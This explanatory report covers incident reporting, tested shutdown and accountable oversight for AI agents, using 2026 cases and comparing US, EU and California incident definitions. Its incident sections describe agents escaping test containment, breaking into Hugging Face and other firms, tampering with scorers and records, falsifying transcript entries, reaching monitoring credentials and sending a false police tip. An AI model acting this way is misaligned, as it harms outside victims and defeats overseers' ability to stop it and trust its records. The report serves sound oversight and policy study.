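# Incident reporting, tested shutdown and accountable oversight for AI agents

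## What are incident reporting, tested shutdown and accountable oversight?

Incident reporting, tested shutdown and accountable oversight are three safeguards for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on files, accounts and other software with little human supervision. Incident reporting means an organisation notifies a public authority when an agent causes harm or breaches a limit. Tested shutdown means the organisation has tested in advance whether it can stop the agent. Accountable oversight means named people supervise the agent and are held responsible if they fail to do so. Lawmakers, security agencies and commentators often propose the three together, and interest in them grew after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As of December 2026, some rules on these safeguards are law, but many are voluntary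 or still bills.

### An agent that pays invoices

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes an AI agent as a system that directs its own steps and use of tools to pursue a goal someone has given it. An AI assistant answers a question and waits for the next one. A person can ignore a bad answer from an assistant, but an agent may already have moved money by the time anyone sees its mistake.

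Suppose a wholesaler that receives several hundred invoices a month gives an agent access to the mailbox where they arrive, its order and delivery records, and its bank account. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery. If they match and the sum is below $5,000, the agent sends the payment. It sends all other invoices to a clerk for approval.

This agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, handles everything else. It sends the model instructions, the text of an invoice and a list of available tools. The model produces a request, for example to pay a certain supplier $1,840. The harness checks whether the agent is allowed to do that and, if so, passes the request to the bank. It then sends the bank's reply to the model, and the cycle repeats until the invoices run out or someone interrupts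 it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) counts both code and configuration as part of the harness, and distinguishes them from the environment in which the agent does its task. Here, the environment is the wholesaler's mailbox, records and bank account.

If the wholesaler writes the $5,000 limit into the instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows them. If the harness enforces the limit in code, it holds whatever the model produces, unless the code has a flaw that the agent can exploit. *Trustworthy agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, makes the general point that a well-trained model can still go wrong through a badly configured harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment. The US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) advise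 organisations to assume that agents will often find such flaws. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

The agencies write "SI agents" throughout, where SI stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order covers the same technologies as the definition of AI in federal statute, so an "SI agent" in American guidance is an AI agent. Older regulations and contracts keep the old wording.

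### Developers, deployers and evaluators

Several organisations are usually involved in building, testing and using one agent. An AI company trained the model that the wholesaler's agent runs on, and a software firm built the harness and sells the finished product. Both are developers. The wholesaler, which uses the agent in its own business, is the deployer. An evaluator tests the model or the agent, and may be part of the developer or an outside firm. These roles can overlap, as when a large AI company trains a model, tests it and uses it in its own offices.

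Each organisation knows and controls something different. The AI company can retrain the model but has never seen the wholesaler's payment rules. The wholesaler can cancel the agent's access to the bank, but it cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or the harness. For this reason, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that organisations sharing a system need comparable accounts of what an agent did, which boundary it crossed and what followed.

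Evaluators can also cause incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that the firm Irregular ran on an OpenAI model. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, the target's made-up name matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. A full account of the incident requires records from both Irregular and OpenAI.

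### Incident reporting

An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit that someone has set for it. Each law narrows this definition differently. NIST, NSA and CISA use a more specific term, "control incident", for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits on its task or the means of human oversight. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

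Suppose the wholesaler's agent receives a bill for $8,000 and, without being told to, pays it as two sums of $4,000, which bypasses the clerk's review. This fits the definition of a control incident. If the clerk happens to notice the two drafts before the agent sends them, the event is better described as a near miss, meaning it did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. Now suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice for the agent to pay a different account, a trick known as prompt injection. Because an attacker directed the resulting payment, the agencies treat it as instructed and not primarily as a control incident, even though the wholesaler still loses its money.

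*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation, makes a related distinction between attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. Prompt injection is an attack, while a payment ten times too large because the model misread a decimal point is a malfunction. The two need different repairs, and an investigator may not know at first which one has occurred.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), workshop slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates three activities, though people often use "reporting" for everything an organisation does after an incident.

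| Activity | Purpose | When | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gives an authority a view of what goes wrong across the industry | After an incident, within a fixed period | Usually a company notifies an authority |
| Information sharing | Helps everyone learn and prevent harm | Continuously | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another |
| Incident response | Contains the damage and repairs it | As soon as someone identifies the incident | The organisation's own teams work with the people affected |

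At the wholesaler, incident response means that the clerk halts the agent, calls the bank and reviews last month's payments. Incident reporting is the formal notice to the authority, if a law covers the event. Information sharing is when the software firm warns other developers that agents may split payments to get under a limit. The Forum cautions that a duty to report cannot replace the ability to respond, and that sharing schemes should not trigger reporting duties by accident. It has a stake in the second point because it runs a sharing channel for its members, but the worry is reasonable, since a company will tell competitors about fewer weaknesses if it fears a legal filing each time.

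A report is mainly useful to people outside the organisation that files it. The wholesaler already knows about its split payments, but other firms with the same product do not, and neither does an authority that might receive reports of the same fault from many firms.

### Tested shutdown

Shutdown limits damage while it is still happening. An operator might respond to a misbehaving agent in four ways, each with different effects.

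- *Throttling* slows the agent or narrows what it can do. The wholesaler might allow one payment an hour, or lower the limit to $100.
- *Pausing* suspends the agent's work but keeps its memory and its place in the task, so that it can carry on later.
- *Stopping* ends the work. A thorough stop also cancels the agent's credentials, the keys and permissions through which it reaches the mailbox and the bank.
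- *Reversing* undoes what the agent has already done. The wholesaler asks the bank to recall a payment, and the bank may or may not manage it.

Stopping an agent does not repair what it has already done, and some of its actions can still take effect afterwards. If the invoice agent has queued forty payments at the bank for Friday morning and the clerk closes its window on Thursday night, the bank will still send them. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky makes this point about telecoms networks, where a queued change or a task that the agent has handed to another process can go ahead after the visible interface has closed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* also notes that an instruction to stop is worth little while the agent can still use its tools.

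This is why shutdown needs to be tested. In a stand-down drill, staff order an agent to stop, then check that it has lost its access and stopped acting. The wholesaler could run one with dummy invoices and a test account, give the order halfway through the batch, and check the account for any payments that left afterwards. The agent's own status screen would not be sufficient evidence that it had stopped. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations drill agents together if they work together, since tests of single agents can miss what several can do jointly.

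### Accountable oversight

Someone has to decide when to stop an agent and when to report an incident, and both decisions have drawbacks. Stopping the invoice agent leaves suppliers unpaid and a clerk with several hundred invoices to check by hand. Reporting a failure invites questions from regulators and customers. Making a specific person accountable for the agent gives that person a reason to act sooner, when the organisation would otherwise be tempted to wait and see.

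The person responsible for oversight needs authority, information and a duty to act on warnings, as well as a place on the organisation chart. At the wholesaler, the finance manager might hold this role. She can halt the agent without asking permission, she sees the bank's record of payments as well as the agent's summary, and her employer will hold her to account if she ignores a warning. The arrangement is weaker if any of these is missing. For example, a manager who sees only the agent's summary may approve a month of split payments in good faith.

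The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom treat unclear responsibility for AI agents as a separate risk. Their spring 2026 guidance lists accountability as one of five kinds of risk from agents, alongside excessive privileges, poor design, unwanted behaviour and the structure of the system, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). The agencies call for explicit accountability, human oversight and the introduction of agents in small steps.

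### Why the three depend on one another

These safeguards depend on one another. Suppose the wholesaler's agent starts paying old invoices a second time on a Friday evening. The clerk on duty notices, but unless she knows she is allowed to stop the agent, she will spend an hour trying to reach the finance manager while the payments continue. After she stops it, the investigation depends on records. If the harness kept its log on the same temporary machine as the agent, and the shutdown wiped that machine, the wholesaler can report little more than that money went missing. If the agent had permission to edit the log, any record that survives may also be unreliable.

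When an agent malfunctions, ending its process at once saves money but may destroy the working memory that would explain the fault. Pausing the agent preserves that memory, but some part of the agent may still be running. Under the October guidance, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for failures of their monitoring, and should preserve the model and its surroundings as far as an investigation requires. Before they restart an agent, they should confirm that the logging and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders, who can be held accountable for these checks, should be satisfied with the level of risk before work starts or resumes.

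Accountable oversight depends on incident reporting and tested shutdown. Blaming the finance manager for payments she could neither see nor stop would be unfair and would not prevent the next ones. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence in Eurasia Review, proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside an agent's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. The most useful part of this standard is the time limit, which for the wholesaler is the time before the bank settles a payment. That might be a day for one kind of transfer and a few seconds for another.

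### Where the ideas came from

The best-known model for learning from reports comes from aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report errors and near misses confidentially. Medicine took up the idea later. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine recommended mandatory reporting of serious harm to patients and voluntary reporting of lesser errors.

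Industrial machinery has long had emergency stops. Machine safety standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and first bringing the machine to a controlled halt, because a sudden loss of power can be dangerous. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a bank transfer or a database change raises a similar problem.

An AI agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being stopped if interruptions reduce its reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms already avoid this problem and that others need only a modification to do so. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent that is uncertain what its human overseer wants, and found that this uncertainty can give it a reason to let the overseer switch it off.

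Cybersecurity contributed the routine of preparing for an incident, containing it, recovering and reporting. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on this routine to 1991, with a new publication in 2004 and revisions in 2012 and 2025. The earlier editions helped organisations set up a response function, and the latest treats response as part of an organisation's whole security strategy. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to add AI to this practice, and the guidance of October 2026 is one result. That guidance required a change of perspective, because the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The five countries' agencies had published their own guidance more than five months earlier, so the National Law Review's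 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* overstates the novelty of the October guidance in calling it the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about mitigating the risks of agents.

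## What happened in 2026 that brought these proposals forward?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside organisation. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who thinks the true number is above 80. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside evaluator have each published an account of it.

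### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It also switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking, to find the limit of the models' ability. It tested two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells with safeguards on, and a highly persistent research model that it never intended to release.

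The containment failed more than once. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. A team at the company noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

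Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. These events bear mainly on the proposal for accountable oversight. On 27 June the staff knew which run was misbehaving and decided to let it continue. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were messaging one another, although another team had seen this happen in May.

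### The break-in and its discovery

The main events, in UTC, were as follows.

- *8 July.* Just after midnight, agents reach the internet again, one day after testing resumed.
- *11 July.* Agents extract confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 and run their first commands there at 16:07. Within 13 hours of running code on a single machine, they have administrative access to several clusters of machines.
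- *13 July.* Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face cuts off their access the same day, according to the blogger Dubach.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face announces the intrusion. It has told law enforcement but does not know whose model is responsible.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 July.* A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03 to agents breaking into its own infrastructure. Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.
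- *20 July.* OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face.
- *21 July.* OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring picked out the intrusion from routine security data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the agents came eleven and a half days after they returned to the internet, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, OpenAI would have had less reason to connect the stolen credentials with a break-in elsewhere. Incident reporting helped here even though the report came from the victim, which could not name the source.

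The response also shows why a shutdown needs testing. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Some of the agents active that day had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents left behind, so ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger from them. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later the company found another version of the model that had little traffic, and shut that down too.

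OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets related to the tests, according to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

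### What METR found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a third from the research group Redwood. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

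Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the required attack. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag without solving the task, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did later was aimed at defeating this check by tampering with the target, the records or the scorer. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

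Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, later concluded that they seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the scorer worked. Some agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Stopping a single agent would therefore have left a large joint project running, which supports holding drills that cover groups of agents.

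METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents had made it look as if they ran one command when they had run another. All the cases it saw were small in scale, but they are a practical reason to keep records that agents cannot alter.

METR's report has limitations. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text.

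### Anthropic's break-ins and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two firms left the internet connection open, although Claude's instructions said it had no internet access. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not need to break out of its test environment to get online.

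In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, much as in the OpenAI test that Irregular ran. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and continued after recognising that it was real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. In the third test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

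Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and identified the three cases the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. These cases are far more relevant to detection and reporting than to shutdown, because nobody was watching the harmful runs closely enough to interrupt them.

In August Anthropic found a set of transcripts it had missed in its first search. They included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

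Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued in most replays. An early incident report can help warn victims even if it is wrong about the cause, so a reporting system has to allow for corrections.

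In another Anthropic case, which involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. The case is relevant to oversight because a person had set those limits and left a gap, and to reporting because the police did not know the tip existed.

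Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that, according to the police department, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated test and told the department on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

### Cases from the UK, Australia and Google

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted on real accounts and services. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, deceived project maintainers there and sent misleading emails. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A letter from the office of US Representative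 Casar (2026) attributes two unsanctioned actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that the task did not require them. The case is a test of incident reporting by evaluators, who may be the first to learn that a developer's model has affected outsiders.

There is less public evidence about the Australian and Google cases. TechRadar lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers public health payments, among the systems that agents affected. It reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Both figures come only from this article, which does not give the dates behind the 84 days. The article also names Meta as one of the four disclosing companies but does not describe a case involving it. On this evidence, the Australian and Google cases are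 relevant to reporting but show little about shutdown or oversight.

### How long detection and notice took

The table sets out the dates for each event. A dash means that the accounts above give no date.

| Event | Detection | Stop | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: alert on 19 July | Hugging Face cuts access on 13 July; OpenAI begins stopping runs on 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
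| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | 24 July | All cyber evaluations halted on 23 July | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached | 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | August | – | By September | September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip, 18 July | 28 September | On discovery | 7 October | 9 October |
| Agents in UK tests act on real accounts | – | – | GitHub users notified, date unknown | 4 August |
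| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian system | – | – | 84 days after the breach, per TechRadar | – |
| Gemini breaches three companies, May | – | – | – | Confirmed after about four months, per TechRadar |

The delays reported in the press cover different periods. The 72-day delay often mentioned for the police tip runs from its submission to Anthropic's discovery of it, and the police dates confirm this. The department waited 81 days to hear. Australia's 84-day delay runs from the breach to the notice, and Google's four-month delay runs from the breach to the company's confirmation, so neither is directly comparable with the 72 days.

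Where the dates are known, developers took much less time to give notice of an incident than to discover it. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the day after its alert. Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three cases three days after identifying them, and the police after nine days. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not shorten the time before discovery, unless the company also had a duty to look for incidents.

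Evidence can also disappear when an incident is discovered late. TechRadar says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim that hears after 84 days has less than a week to save the oldest relevant records. The organisation that Claude entered in January had probably already lost them if it kept logs for only that long.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

These numbers don't measure how likely an AI product is to misbehave. Most of the well-documented cases come from tests in which testers removed an agent's usual safeguards and instructed it to attack something. These agents could reach the internet because of a mistake or a breach of containment. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked its first three break-ins. OpenAI attributes much of the Hugging Face attack to a model that was not available to customers.

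The rates of harmful behavior that Anthropic reported vary greatly with the setting. Its first review, which covered many models and tasks, found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, designed to reproduce the problem. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. A wholesaler with an invoice agent could not use either set of results to estimate its own risk.

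The counts probably also miss some events. Companies can disclose only what they find, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor, too, accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The police tip arose from ordinary web browsing under incomplete instructions, so hacking tests don't explain the whole record.

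### Calls for investigation

In the letter of 10 August, 29 members of Congress requested the logs from OpenAI and asked about all three safeguards: when the company could have halted the Hugging Face attack, which internal rules governed escalation, and how many similar events it had disclosed to governments or affected parties. Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime statute. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued the company, which calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

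METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts. Anthropic has since agreed to an initial eight-week METR investigation of its four break-ins. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information.

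## What must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A law can define a reportable AI incident by the harm it causes or by what the AI system did. The European Union and California mostly define it by harm. The US agencies' October guidance defines it by conduct, and H.R. 9917, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses both. The choice matters for AI agents because a law limited to serious harm would have covered few of the 2026 break-ins, which crossed important limits but caused no reported injuries.

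### Four definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, counts an agent's significant uninstructed actions as a control incident if they compromise an explicit or implied limit on its task or a means of human oversight. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, and an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. It excludes actions that result from an attacker's instructions or from a back door that someone deliberately built into the model. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own severity scores, and list a common scoring scheme as future work.

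H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a duty to report a "covered incident", which is any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
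- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission. Only the second item has a damage threshold. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The text is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced its break-in, so its drafters could not have written the exclusion with that case in mind.

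Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, has the narrowest definition. Three kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind, which does not require actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to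 get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

For comparison, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also defines an AI incident by harm, but most kinds of harm need not be serious. It uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Neither the EU's definition nor California's has such a category.

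### Four events under the four definitions

The following events are invented, but most resemble cases from 2026. None injures anyone or costs more than a few million dollars.

- *The escaped test.* An AI company tests an agent's hacking skills against a made-up firm. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a real firm with the same name and copies its customer records.
- *The tricked payment.* A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the wholesaler's agent sends $40,000 to the fraudster's account.
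- *The deleted database.* A software company's coding agent has orders to stay out of a customer's live systems. It deletes the customer's main database anyway.
- *The blocked attempt.* An agent with the task of fixing a bug offers another organisation's software project some code with a hidden back door and a misleading description. A volunteer reads the code and rejects it.

| Event | Control incident (US guidance) | Covered incident (H.R. 9917) | Serious incident (EU) | Critical safety incident (California) |
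|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped test | Yes, in most versions | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not |
| Tricked payment | No | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| Deleted database | Yes | Arguable | Only if the harm to property is serious | No |
| Blocked attempt | Yes | Arguable | No | No |

The escaped test fits the American guidance fairly well. The agencies mention agents that exploit a mistake in how a person set up a system, so a careless test set-up does not exclude the event. It is less clear whether the agent acted uninstructed, since its operator did tell it to attack a firm of that name. An agent that realises the firm is real and carries on, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, has clearly gone beyond its task, but one with no reason for suspicion is closer to an agent that followed a bad instruction.

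Under H.R. 9917, whether a company must report an agent that breaks out of a hacking test depends on the bill's exclusion for testing. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, so the red-teaming exclusion should stop applying once the agent is inside a stranger's computers. However, the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and a company could argue that a hacking test remains a structured test after its containment fails. The opposing argument is that an attack on a firm that never agreed to take part is not testing, even if it began during a test. The second reading serves the bill's purpose better, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system acts outside the test environment.

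A second gap in the bill concerns unreleased models. The bill applies to companies that make a covered system available to others, and its reporting duty covers "such technology". One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's commercial products could bring the company under the bill, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to report an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

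In the EU, copying the customer records might breach data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. But the AI Act's main reporting duty covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and an agent in a laboratory test usually isn't one. A separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models is more likely to apply. The industry code for that duty covers a model's whole lifecycle, but the Act exempts much research and testing before release, so it is again hardest to tell whether an unreleased research model is covered.

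California would need evidence of deception, such as the agent falsifying its records to hide the break-in, as some of OpenAI's agents did. The law excludes evaluations that a developer designed to elicit the behaviour in question, but a hacking test is meant to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. The deception part of the definition could therefore apply, although the state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

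#### The payment, the database and the blocked attempt

The payment the agent was tricked into making is not a control incident, because an attacker directed it. TechRadar's opinion article calls this exclusion a blind spot. The agencies have a reason for the distinction, since defending against a fraudster is different work from correcting an agent that departs from its task unprompted. The exclusion would matter less if another category covered the payment. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update of its general incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Until NIST publishes it, an organisation that follows only the October definition could leave one of the best-known kinds of agent failure out of its reports.

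Read literally, H.R. 9917 might cover the payment. The agent pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and the bill's definition of loss of control has no exception for attackers. The drafters probably did not mean this. On the same reading, a large AI company would have to report every successful prompt injection it learned of, however small, and the authority would receive many reports of little interest.

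The deleted database is a control incident because the agent disobeyed an order to stay out of the live systems. If the customer had asked it to "clean up old tables" and it had misjudged which ones were old, the event would look more like an ordinary malfunction within its task. H.R. 9917 gives the example of systems that disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", which would probably include a hospital's records but might not include a shoe shop's.

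Under the October definition, the blocked attempt was a control incident, even though the volunteer prevented the harm. A control incident does not require harm, and the agent had already deceived an outsider without instructions by the time the volunteer read the code. If the harness had held back the message before it left the company, the event would have stopped short of a control incident and counted as a near miss. The same reasoning applies to Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip, which a spam filter caught. Nobody had told the model not to submit forms, but its operator presumably did not want it to invent evidence in a murder case, and the guidance covers implied limits.

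The EU and California definitions don't cover the blocked attempt. This is a weakness of definitions based on harm, because the agent might make the same attempt the next day on a project where nobody reads the code. But a company can usually tell whether somebody died or a power station stopped, while people can disagree about whether an agent's action was "significant" or what its "goal" was. Vague terms do little damage in voluntary guidance, but in a law with penalties they make it easier for a company's lawyers to decide that an event does not qualify.

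### The duties in force and the duties proposed

The table gives the position in December 2026. A dash marks a point that remains unconfirmed.

| Measure | Status | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies since 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules start later | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish |
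| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Law since August 2025; the Code is voluntary | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No general duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Reports exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
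| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports by the office |
| H.R. 9477 | Bill | – | Department of Commerce, as reported | 7 days, as reported | – |
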